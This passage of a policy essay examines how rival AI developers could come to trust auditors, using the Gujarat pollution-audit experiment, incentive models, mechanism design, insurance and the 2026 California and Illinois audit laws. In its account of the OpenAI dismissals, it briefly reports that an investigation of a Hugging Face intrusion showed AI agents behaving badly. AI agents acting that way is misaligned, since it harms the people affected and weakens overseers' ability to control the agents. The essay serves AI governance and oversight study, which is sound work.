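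Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, warns in Jefferson Public Radio's report that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business, where sellers could shop for favourable ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking companies to admit several evaluation groups and let them keep full editorial control. Extra evaluators would then make shopping harder, because the developer couldn't suppress an unfavourable verdict.

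Letting developers commission audits may also have a benefit. Stahl and Strausz (2012), in *Certification in Concentrated Markets*, find that society does better when the seller initiates certification instead of the buyer, because a seller's request signals quality. But a developer can send that signal by volunteering for an audit, without choosing the auditor or setting the fee.

### An experiment in Gujarat

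Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when companies lose that choice. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential must submit yearly environmental audits, and they had always hired and paid the auditors. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors never took all the measurements.

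The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The 20% rate was public, but the visits were unannounced. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

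| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that engineers put there | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "compliant" readings by auditors over engineers, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

False reports of compliance thus fell by about 80%. Under the old system, engineers found 44% of readings over the limit. If auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, they passed about 65% of the dirty ones (29 / 44). The same calculation gives about 14% under the reform. Restraint in the running example can hold with a miss rate of up to 36%.

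Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly where the reform applied, so better auditors joining the reformed system can't explain the result. The contract was the main cause of such a firm's errors, and a rival that judged the firm by its qualifications or general reputation would have missed it.

The plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The size of the reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings.

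Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues expect the effect of each change to depend on the others. For instance, if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeat checks.

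Before the reform, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable, but this didn't improve them because nobody who paid for an audit wanted it to be accurate. The reform changed the incentives and made facts about the new system public, including the rate of repeat checks.

AI audits would be harder to reform in this way. A second team can measure smoke from the same chimney ten days later, but it can't as easily reassess whether managers would give up a lead. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign and a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity.

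### Paying AI auditors for vigilance

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models how a government might pay AI auditors when it can't tell good ones from bad. A good auditor spends one unit more than a bad one and, in the main example, catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. A bad auditor never catches one. Companies can see which kind of auditor they have before they decide whether to be safe, so they may be safe always, never, or only when the auditor is good.

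One scheme pays a bounty for each unsafe company caught. The other, which Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, pays every auditor but takes the money back if the government finds that the auditor missed something. With a payment of 1.2, auditors earn:

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: good auditor | Bounty: bad auditor | Vigilant: good auditor | Vigilant: bad auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
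| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a bad auditor always earns more than a good one, because a good auditor deters companies from behaving unsafely and so has no violations to collect a bounty on. Under vigilant incentives, a good auditor earns more in the last row, where its quality makes companies behave safely.

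Bova and colleagues then simulate 50 auditors and 50 companies that occasionally try a new strategy and tend to copy more successful peers. With bounties, auditors stop investing, and companies remain unsafe wherever they would have been without auditors. With vigilant incentives, many auditors become good and risk falls, though some auditors grow complacent once companies are safe. Vigilant incentives can also slow companies down when the danger is too small to justify it. The benefits are weaker with ten companies, which is closer to the number in the frontier market.

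The scheme assumes that developers know more about the auditor than the government does. If developers couldn't see an auditor's quality, a single auditor's investment would no longer change their behaviour. The bottom row of the table would then disappear, leaving only the two rows in which a bad auditor earns more than a good one.

It also assumes that the government discovers every violation an auditor misses. If the government discovers only a fraction m of them, a bad auditor in the bottom row keeps the payment g with probability 1 − m, and being good is worthwhile only if gm exceeds 1. A payment of 1.2 works if the government finds at least 84% of missed violations. If it finds one in ten, it has to pay more than 10.

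### Money, access and the OpenAI dismissals

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says that developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers under the leading US proposals for private verification. It would prefer that insurers put their own capital behind the assessments. Siegel-Singh told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. The results from Gujarat support pooling, but mainly when an outside body also assigns the evaluator. Evaluators paid from the pool still have to please developers if the developers decide whom to admit.

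METR has declined payment from the developers it evaluates, but it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. This removes the pressure that fees would create, but METR still depends on the developers for access. Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, has heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

The investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion shows the effects of access. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records, and they published what OpenAI calls an independent investigation on the same day as the company's own report. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), their report revealed how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. An evaluator under OpenAI's control would be unlikely to have published those findings.

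Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact. Korbak says the company told him the reason was the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. The third, Jasmine Wang, says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and never removed it, although she had asked it to (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

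OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It told NPR, KJZZ's source, that all three researchers had violated policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also said, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them. METR declined to comment.

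Outsiders have too little evidence to decide between these accounts. Dismissing METR's main contact without a written explanation looks bad, but even a restrained developer has secrets and may have to dismiss people who mishandle them. OpenAI's record on audits is also inconclusive. It let METR in, but Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has criticised OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states.

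An evaluator can lose information whichever account is true. The former employees wrote in their joint letter that the dismissals were discouraging colleagues from speaking openly. Suppose an evaluator catches half of racing developers from documents alone and half of the rest because staff talk to it freely, so that it misses 25%. If staff stop talking, it misses 50%, and p/q falls from 3.2 to 1.6.

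Rivals can't see whether staff have stopped talking. A rival that believes OpenAI's account may still put the miss rate at 25%, while one that believes the former employees may put it at 50%. In the running example, a rival does better to abandon restraint once the expected miss rate exceeds 35.6%, so it should stop relying on the evaluator if it thinks there is more than a 42% chance that staff have stopped talking. Although everybody read about the same dismissals, the news may have pushed rivals' estimates of the evaluator's miss rate further apart.

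### When reputation is enough

The usual defence of paid evaluators is that nobody will buy a certificate from an evaluator known to certify anyone who pays. Strausz regards proven cases of corrupt certification as relatively rare, and Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal. METR's reports would likewise be worth much less if METR were caught hiding something.

In Gujarat, however, the regulator wanted accurate audits, but the plants hired the auditors and wanted lenient ones, so a reputation for leniency brought in business. Reputation gives an evaluator a reason to be accurate only if its income depends on readers who want the truth and eventually find out when the evaluator was wrong.

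In Strausz's model, buyers always discover a false certificate because they use the product. A rival that relied on one might find out only if the racing developer's conduct became public. Suppose a corrupt certificate is exposed with probability d. The certifier in the earlier example then needs a future worth 6/d rounds of honest income to refuse the bribe, which is 24 rounds if a quarter of corrupt certificates are exposed and 60 if a tenth are. Delay also makes the bribe more attractive. If δ is 0.9, the future is worth nine rounds, which exceeds the six needed when exposure is certain and immediate. If exposure takes another five rounds, the certifier loses only 5.3 rounds of income, so the bribe is worth taking.

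Repeat audits could expose more errors. Suppose an evaluator audits five developers a year and values next year's income at 90% of this year's. Its future income is then worth about 47 rounds. If an independent team repeats 20% of its audits and detects 75% of the false certificates among them, d is 0.15 and the evaluator's future income needs to be worth only 40 rounds, so its reputation should keep it honest.

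Honest evaluators also make mistakes, and readers may not be able to tell a mistake from a bribe. If one developer in five is racing and an honest evaluator misses 25% of them, each audit has a 0.75% chance (0.2 × 0.25 × 0.15) of producing an innocent error that the second team finds. If readers abandon the evaluator after any such error, its expected future falls from 47 rounds to 34, which is too short for it to resist the bribe. If they forgive the first error, a corrupt evaluator can sell at least one certificate safely. Readers therefore need the second team's evidence to judge why an error happened.

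## Arrangements that need less agreement about the evaluator

Repeat audits can help keep an evaluator honest, but rival developers who distrust the evaluator may also distrust the team that repeats its work. Some arrangements reduce this problem by relying less on what developers think of an evaluator, or on what they expect other developers to think of it.

### The Wilson doctrine

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that would lead self-interested people to produce it. Much of the theory assumes a common prior, and some of the rules it recommends work only if the assumption is exactly right. In 1988, for example, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that a seller could sometimes take the buyers' entire gain from an auction by exploiting the buyers' beliefs about one another. According to Bergemann and Morris's *An Introduction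 into Robust Mechanism Design* (2012), Zvika Neeman found in 2004 that this fails when buyers' beliefs don't correspond one-to-one with how much they value the goods.

The economist Robert Wilson had criticised such assumptions in 1987. Traders may have common knowledge of an auction's rules, but seldom of the probabilities one trader assigns to another's preferences. Wilson expected game theory to progress through "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge", a view now known as the Wilson doctrine.

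A second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, meets this standard. Suppose a painting is worth 10 to you. Bidding 12 instead of 10 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between 10 and 12, and then you pay more than the painting is worth to you. Bidding 8 instead of 10 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between 8 and 10, and then you miss the chance to buy the painting for less than 10. Bidding 10 is therefore your best choice whatever you believe about the other bidders.

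Bergemann and Morris built a general theory on this idea using Harsanyi's types. Assuming less common knowledge means allowing more types, so they look for rules that work for every possible set of types. In *Robust mechanism design*, they show that for a large class of problems this is the same as requiring that

uᵢ(f(θ), θ) ≥ uᵢ(f(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θ).

Here θ is everyone's private information, f(θ) is the outcome the rule selects when all report honestly, and θ′ᵢ is any false report by player i. The condition says that if the others report honestly, no player would regret reporting honestly, even after learning everyone's private information. It contains no probabilities, so it doesn't depend on the players' beliefs. The equivalence can fail in some cases where the players' payments to one another must sum to zero.

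### A fine large enough for sceptics

In the running example, a developer gains 1/3 by racing, whatever its rival does. If racing were certain to bring a fine of more than 1/3, holding back would therefore be the better choice, whatever the developer believed about its rival.

In practice, someone has to detect the racing. Suppose an evaluator catches 80% of developers that race during an agreed slowdown and wrongly accuses 10% of those that hold back. Holding back is better if the fine F satisfies

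(0.80 − 0.10) × F > 1/3,

so F must exceed 0.48. A sceptic who thinks the evaluator catches only 40% would hold back only if F exceeded 1.11. If the government sets the fine just above 1.11, every developer that puts the figure at 40% or more should hold back. A developer still needs an opinion of the evaluator, but it no longer needs to know its rivals' opinions, or what they think of its own. The fine removes every level of Heath's regress above the first.

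A large enough fine also removes the equilibrium in which everyone races, because holding back is then the best response even to a rival that races. Economists say that a rule partially implements an outcome if the outcome is one of its equilibria, and fully implements it if there is no other. Certificates in the running example achieve at most partial implementation, because everyone racing is still an equilibrium. Full implementation is usually harder. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, explains that full implementation under all beliefs requires a substantially stronger condition than the one above. Roughly, one player's private information must not matter too much to the others.

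### What robustness costs

The larger fine also falls on developers that the evaluator wrongly accuses. With a 10% rate of false accusations, a fine of 0.48 costs a restrained developer 0.05 on average and reduces the value of joint restraint from 0.67 to 0.62. A fine of 1.11 reduces it to 0.56. To persuade a sceptic who thinks the evaluator catches only 20% of racing developers, the fine would have to be 3.33. Joint restraint would then be worth 1/3, no more than joint racing without fines. No fine could persuade someone who thinks the evaluator accuses restrained and racing developers equally often.

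A government that knew what developers believed could set a lower fine. One that doesn't know, and wants to be safe in the worst case, may have to keep the fine higher. The survey reports a similar result for auctions. Under a regularity condition, a seller who plans for the worst beliefs that buyers might hold about one another can do no better than a rule that gives each buyer a best choice whatever the others do.

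Sometimes no useful rule exists. Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) consider people who each have several pieces of private information that also matter to the others. They prove that, except in special cases, a rule without random choices can be robust only if it selects the same outcome whatever people report.

Suppose a government wants to pause AI development only when companies' private information justifies it. Each company knows how dangerous its next model seems and how soon it will be ready, and both facts matter to its rivals. If the government relies on what the companies tell it, its robust options are generally to pause whatever they say or never to pause. It can do better with evidence that companies can't falsify, or by making someone other than the developers pay for misjudging them.

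### An auditor from each side

Suppose A and B each name an auditor, both auditors examine both companies, and a company gets a certificate only if both pass it. A thinks its own auditor passes 25% of racing developers, and fears that B's would pass anyone. A can still conclude that a racing B would get a certificate at most 25% of the time, because A's auditor must pass it too. B can reason the same way about its own auditor, so both can put q at 0.25 or less without agreeing about either auditor.

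This arrangement also makes it easier for A to predict B's opinion. A only has to know that B trusts the auditor B chose, not what B thinks of A's auditor.

If a racing developer must pass two evaluators, q falls from 25% to 6% when the evaluators' mistakes are independent and stays at 25% when they make the same mistakes. Shopping for a verdict between two evaluators, by contrast, raised q from 25% to 44%.

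However, a larger share of restrained developers will fail. If each auditor passes 90% of them, 81% pass both. If five developers each named an auditor and required unanimity, only 59% would pass. An auditor could also abuse its veto. Suppose B's auditor always passes B but fails A half the time without good reason, while A's auditor passes each company 90% of the time. Both companies then get certificates in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 41% of cases. With q at 0.25, p/q is 1.6, below the 2.25 that restraint requires. A third auditor could settle disputes, but A and B would then have to agree on that auditor, though only for disputed cases.

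### Joint inspection

In a joint inspection, both sides examine the same thing together. Neither has to rely on someone else's report, and each can see what the other sees, so the result can become common knowledge between them. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo cites as a model the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

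Amodo proposes to check narrow claims without requiring the developer to reveal its model weights or training data. One such claim is that a group of chips is only running existing models, not training new ones. Amodo is building a pilot system that repeats computations to check what the chips did. Suppose inspectors repeat a random 5% of jobs, and a forbidden training run takes 100 jobs. If repeating a forbidden job always exposes it, the chance that the whole run goes undetected is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Both sides can calculate this themselves, so they don't need to agree about the inspectors' judgement. They do have to trust the equipment, and Amodo has an interest in persuading them to trust it.

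A developer could still train a model in a data centre that it hasn't declared. Inspections also show what a developer is doing, not what it would do if nobody were watching. This difference matters less if inspections are continuous, because a rival would notice racing within days and could respond in time.

### Blind tests with planted faults

An evaluator may work harder than usual if it knows it is being tested, so a blind proficiency test hides planted faults among real cases. For example, a regulator could insert falsified computing logs into the records that a consenting developer gives its auditor.

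Sceptics could design the faults themselves. Suppose A and B each contribute 60 falsifications that they expect the evaluator to miss, and it misses 12 of A's. The 95% confidence interval for its miss rate on A's falsifications runs from about 11% to 32%, entirely below the 36% limit for restraint. A can hardly object that falsifications it designed were too easy, and B knows that. Neither has to rely on its earlier opinion of the evaluator or estimate how many developers are restrained.

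The regulator should deposit a sealed list of the planted faults before the test. Otherwise a racing developer could claim that a real falsification was part of the test. The regulator also has to keep the list from the developer's management, which might warn the auditor so that the certificates look more reliable.

The startup Lucid Computing is testing verification equipment in a similar way. According to Amodo, a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan, and publishes both failures and successes.

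Such tests can measure only how well an evaluator finds things that a tester can plant. Forging a log or meeting minutes is much easier than giving a company's board a secret intention to race.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

Under the compulsory liability insurance that AI Frontiers proposes, an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money.

Suppose an accident would cost 1,000, and each year a restrained developer has a 1% chance of causing one and a racing developer a 4% chance. Annual premiums of 10 and 40 would just cover the expected losses, so an insurer that mistakes a racing developer for a restrained one loses 30 a year on average. If one developer in five is racing, an auditor that misses 60% of them costs the insurer 3.6 a year per developer insured, and one that misses 25% costs it 1.5. The insurer would therefore pay up to 2.1 more a year per developer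 for the better auditor.

Rivals could look at the insurance premium instead of estimating the auditor's miss rate. They would only need to believe that the insurer is competent and wants to avoid losses. The insurer would probably still need auditors, and Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification is what would allow an insurance market to emerge. But the insurer would choose the auditor and pay for the auditor's mistakes.

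An insurer may care more about precautions than its customers do. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, whose author works for an AI insurance company, gives the example of fire. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours' houses. The owner has little reason to pay for that extra protection, but a company that insures most of the street benefits from it.

These incentives depend on liability law. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work without liability. If a developer never has to compensate anyone, its insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to distinguish between careful and careless developers.

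They also weaken when losses exceed the insurer's capital. If the insurer in the example has only 100 to lose, mistaking a racing developer for a restrained one costs it 3 a year instead of 30, and the better auditor is worth only 0.21 more. The worst AI accidents could bankrupt any insurer. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the think tank CSIS wants Congress to prepare government support for catastrophic losses that the private market can't absorb. That could keep insurers in the market, but it would give them less reason to worry about accidents the government paid for. CSIS also wants a federal database of AI incidents, because insurers lack the past loss data they need to set premiums.

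Trout (2024) proposes charging developers a compulsory insurance fee for each large training run, based mainly on the run's effective computing power. Nobody would have to judge a developer's disposition. But a restrained developer and a racing one would pay the same fee for the same run, so the fee could discourage large runs without rewarding other kinds of restraint.

### Paying to be believed

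A developer could also try to prove its restraint by giving up something valuable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this idea for governments, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that, if it gained an overwhelming advantage through AI, it would not use it to threaten their survival. An adversary that isn't convinced might attack first. The paper is about not exploiting a lead, whereas restrained developers may avoid taking one, but both have to persuade rivals that they will keep a promise when breaking it would benefit them.

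Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of cost:

| Kind of cost | When it falls due | Does keeping the promise avoid or recover it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | Disgrace for breaking a public vow |
| Sunk | Now | No | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment | Later | No | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible | Now | Yes | A deposit that a third party returns |

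Sunk costs work badly, as the running example shows. Suppose B holds back only if it believes A is restrained. A restrained A gets 2/3 if B believes this and 1/3 if not, so it would accept a sunk cost of up to 1/3 to be believed. A racing A gets 1 if B believes it is restrained and 1/3 if not, so it would accept up to 2/3. A racing developer can therefore match any sunk cost a restrained one would accept. Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about states, arguing that an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from preventing an early attack. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

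A sunk cost can still be informative if it is larger for one type of developer than for the other. A six-week delay would distinguish a restrained developer from a racing one if the restrained developer would lose less than 1/3 from it and the racing developer would lose more than 2/3 because it values its lead more.

If A loses a deposit of more than 1/3 whenever it races, it does better to hold back even if it is the racing type. B doesn't learn A's type, but no longer needs to. In Patell and Guest's models, tying hands and reducible costs likewise restrain both types if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. A penalty can also reveal a state's type, but only if an aggressive state would rather fight immediately than have an advantage it couldn't use.

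The most effective costs still require someone to establish whether A broke its promise. This is a smaller problem for Patell and Guest, since an attack on another country's survival would usually be obvious. A developer can race in secret, so its rivals would still need an evaluator. The deposit would have to be as large as the fine calculated earlier, and sceptics would again want a larger one. Sunk costs need no evaluator, because everyone can see the payment, but they usually prove little.

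Patell and Guest worry most that the gain from breaking the promise could exceed any feasible penalty. A country that had become vastly richer through AI might not mind losing its deposit. They suggest that the United States could keep AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely, so that the host country could seize them if the United States broke its promise. A developer could make a similar arrangement.

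Intentions can also change. In one of their models, B attacks if the chance that A will turn aggressive exceeds c/V, where c is B's loss from an immediate conflict and V is its loss if A exploited its advantage. If V is ten times c, any chance above 10% is enough. This applies only when the penalty is too small to restrain an aggressive A. A large enough penalty restrains A even if its intentions change, which is an advantage over a certificate that a new chief executive could make obsolete.

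The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed penalties without agreement that a breach had occurred. Any participant could notify the UN Security Council of a serious breach, and sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Under a similar rule, each AI developer could rely on its own evaluator, but false alarms would be a risk. If each of four rivals has an independent 5% chance of raising one in a given year, a restrained developer has a 19% chance of facing at least one.

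The models in *Demonstrating Restraint* still assume that both states start with a common prior about whether A is restrained. This assumption matters little when the penalty is large enough to restrain both types of A, because the states then don't need to agree about A's disposition. But they must still agree about how much A would gain by breaking its promise. If A values the gain at 1/3 and B thinks A values it at 1, a deposit of 0.4 would certainly restrain A but wouldn't reassure B.

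### Disclosure on condition

Developers could also show each other their records. Economists have found that people who can prove what they know often reveal all of it. The most restrained developer publishes its records to distinguish itself. This makes the developers that haven't published look worse, so the next most restrained one publishes too, and so on.

This process can stop if the same records also reveal other information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries that may fight over territory. Country 2 could avoid war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose Country 1 gains 3 by attacking the right place and loses 4 by attacking the wrong one. Without an inspection, Country 1 would lose 0.5 on average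 by attacking, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would know where to attack. Country 2 therefore refuses the inspection, and the countries may go to war even though both would prefer a settlement. In the same way, logs that prove a developer has paused might also reveal its training methods.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each player can commit to a rule that depends on the other players' rules. Country 2's rule can be to admit inspectors only if Country 1 has committed to a fair settlement and to leaving the weak point alone, and otherwise to reveal nothing and respond as harshly as it can. With such rules, every efficient outcome can be an equilibrium, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure while the other players punished it.

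Two players who each wait for the other to disclose could wait forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with programs that can run one another. Each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise checks whether the other program would disclose and cooperate. The unconditional cases end the chain of checks, but they also leave the programs slightly open to exploitation. If ε is 1%, a player can gain at most about 2% of the highest possible payoff by deviating.

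No existing institution or AI system can make commitments this transparent, as DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge. Two developers could use a simpler version in which each deposits its audit records with a notary, who releases both sets only when both are complete. The notary would have to be honest but wouldn't have to judge either developer's safety disposition. The notary couldn't stop either developer from misusing the other's records after the release.

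DiGiovanni and Clifton assume a common prior and, more importantly for audits, that nobody can disclose anything false. If developers need an auditor to confirm that the records are genuine, they again have to agree about the auditor's reliability, at least for that task.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

More information about rivals can also be dangerous. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In this model, the risk of disaster rises as teams learn more about one another.

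Suppose two teams have capabilities that are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. Each team chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is the chance that its AI works without a disaster. A team's performance is its capability minus its safety. The team with the higher performance always wins, and the loser gets nothing.

If capabilities are public, the leading team can use its whole lead for safety and still win. With a lead of 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe. The average chance of disaster is 42%. If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is to use half of it for safety, and the chance of disaster is 33%. Teams that don't know they are nearly tied have less reason to cut their precautions to almost nothing.

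The result depends on the better performer always winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, with a parameter m that measures how decisive a small lead is. A performance lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time if m is 2 and 73% of the time if m is 10. When two rivals know they are equally capable and the loser gets nothing, their equations give a safety level of 2/m, up to a maximum of 1. The rivals therefore take full precautions when m is 2, but have an 80% chance of disaster when m is 10.

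Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless a race is highly decisive, meaning that small leads matter a great deal. Rivals that learn they are far apart compete less, and in less decisive races this benefit outweighs the danger from close rivals. Secrecy can also keep a developer racing when it has no rival. Albert Einstein, whom they quote, later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb.

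These findings don't carry over directly to dispositions, because only capabilities are hidden in these models. Everyone knows how much the rivals mind losing to each other, and no team is disposed to hold back because its rival would. In the running example, making dispositions public reduces restraint but also removes the advantage of racing. Suppose 80% of developers are restrained but nobody can tell which. A restrained developer then thinks its rival is 80% likely to hold back, so it holds back against everyone, and 80% of developers show restraint. If all dispositions became public, restrained developers would race against racing ones, and only 64% would show restraint. However, the average payoff would fall from 0.87 to 0.33 for racing developers and rise from 0.53 to 0.60 for restrained ones.

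Information about dispositions can therefore reduce restraint at first while giving developers a reason to become restrained. But an audit may also reveal capabilities, which is dangerous when developers are close together if a small lead is decisive. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and a small lead may be becoming more decisive as AI speeds up AI research. An auditor could reduce the danger by publishing its judgement of a developer's disposition and giving details of the developer's capabilities only to the government.

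## What current audit laws and agreements assume about evaluators

Laws and agreements increasingly influence how much an auditor publishes and how much it shows only to a government. In 2026, California and Illinois enacted audit laws, and six leading companies met at the White House to sign an accord on audits. A developer deciding whether to rely on a rival's audit would want to know what each law or agreement makes public about the evaluator's reliability, who can check the evaluator's work, and what happens when people disagree about that work.

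### California's register and credential

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on evaluators on 9 September 2026. One, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out "covered" audits, which examine the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Since California already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a covered audit could show whether a developer follows its own framework.

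To register, an auditor files its certifications, a description of its services and an operating procedure that refers to recognised standards, according to a guide to both laws on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings. None of these documents shows how often the auditor has been wrong. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state's Government Operations Agency can then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. But an auditor can miss racing developers without any misconduct, and one that misses 60% of them could look the same on the register as one that misses 25%.

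Lawmakers also loosened the rules on changing jobs. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final law's ban on seeking or accepting one applies only during the audit. An audit firm still may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit.

The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary credential for independent verification organisations. Applicants tell the agency their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows an evaluator to accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as the fees do not depend on the result. Each credentialed evaluator must report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding, but need not report its mistakes.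 It may redact trade secrets and security information if it describes what it removed and why. The agency must also set procedures for withdrawing the credential. Possible grounds include conflicts of interest and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an evaluator's competence, which might include a badly mistaken audit.

Under an earlier draft of the bill, a state commission would have set a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for audits, according to a California Assembly analysis. Legislators removed both standards in August, a change welcomed by BSA, a software industry group. The state will therefore decide who is fit to test AI systems but won't set its own standard for passing, so two evaluators with the same credential could use tests of very different difficulty.

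SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups on standards that include engineers from competing AI companies. This requirement may do more for trust between rivals than the bill's more prominent provisions. Engineers who discuss an evaluation method together can learn what their rivals think of it, and each can see that the others have learned this too.

Neither law requires developers to be audited, but SB 813 provides an incentive. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI system, whether the company was audited to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. The two sides could then argue in court about how good the audit was, so disagreements about evaluators would be heard in public, but only after the harm. The possible legal benefit attracts racing developers as well as restrained ones, so a company's decision to buy an audit is weak evidence of its disposition.

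Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought several of their deadlines forward. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish its credential criteria, and the register should open during 2027. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes credentialed organisations as having "sufficient technical expertise to objectively review" AI systems. But expertise alone doesn't make a review objective, since qualified auditors in Gujarat still reported false readings.

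### What California's experts want next

The executive order also asked a group of experts to recommend stronger rules. One idea it gave them was to make frontier companies house an independent verification organisation in their labs, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The resulting report came out on 16 November. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

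Evaluators would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the experts want California to consider having officials assign evaluators to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Assignment would relieve some of that pressure, because evaluators would no longer need a company's goodwill to get their next job.

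Licensed evaluators would turn California's standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A regulator could compare how several evaluators had judged similar evidence. If one evaluator passed what the others failed, the regulator would know which evaluation to examine, but evaluators that all agreed might have missed the same problem. Rival developers would not see the unredacted findings, so they would have to trust the regulator's opinion of each evaluator.

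They might not need to trust it much. The experts also propose letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. If the state enforced such a cap firmly enough, a developer could hold back without judging its rivals' dispositions, as with the large fine discussed earlier. The proposals have no legal force yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December.

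### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois already requires part of what California's experts recommend. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, developers of the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act and whether its internal controls are good enough to ensure compliance. Among other duties, the company must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

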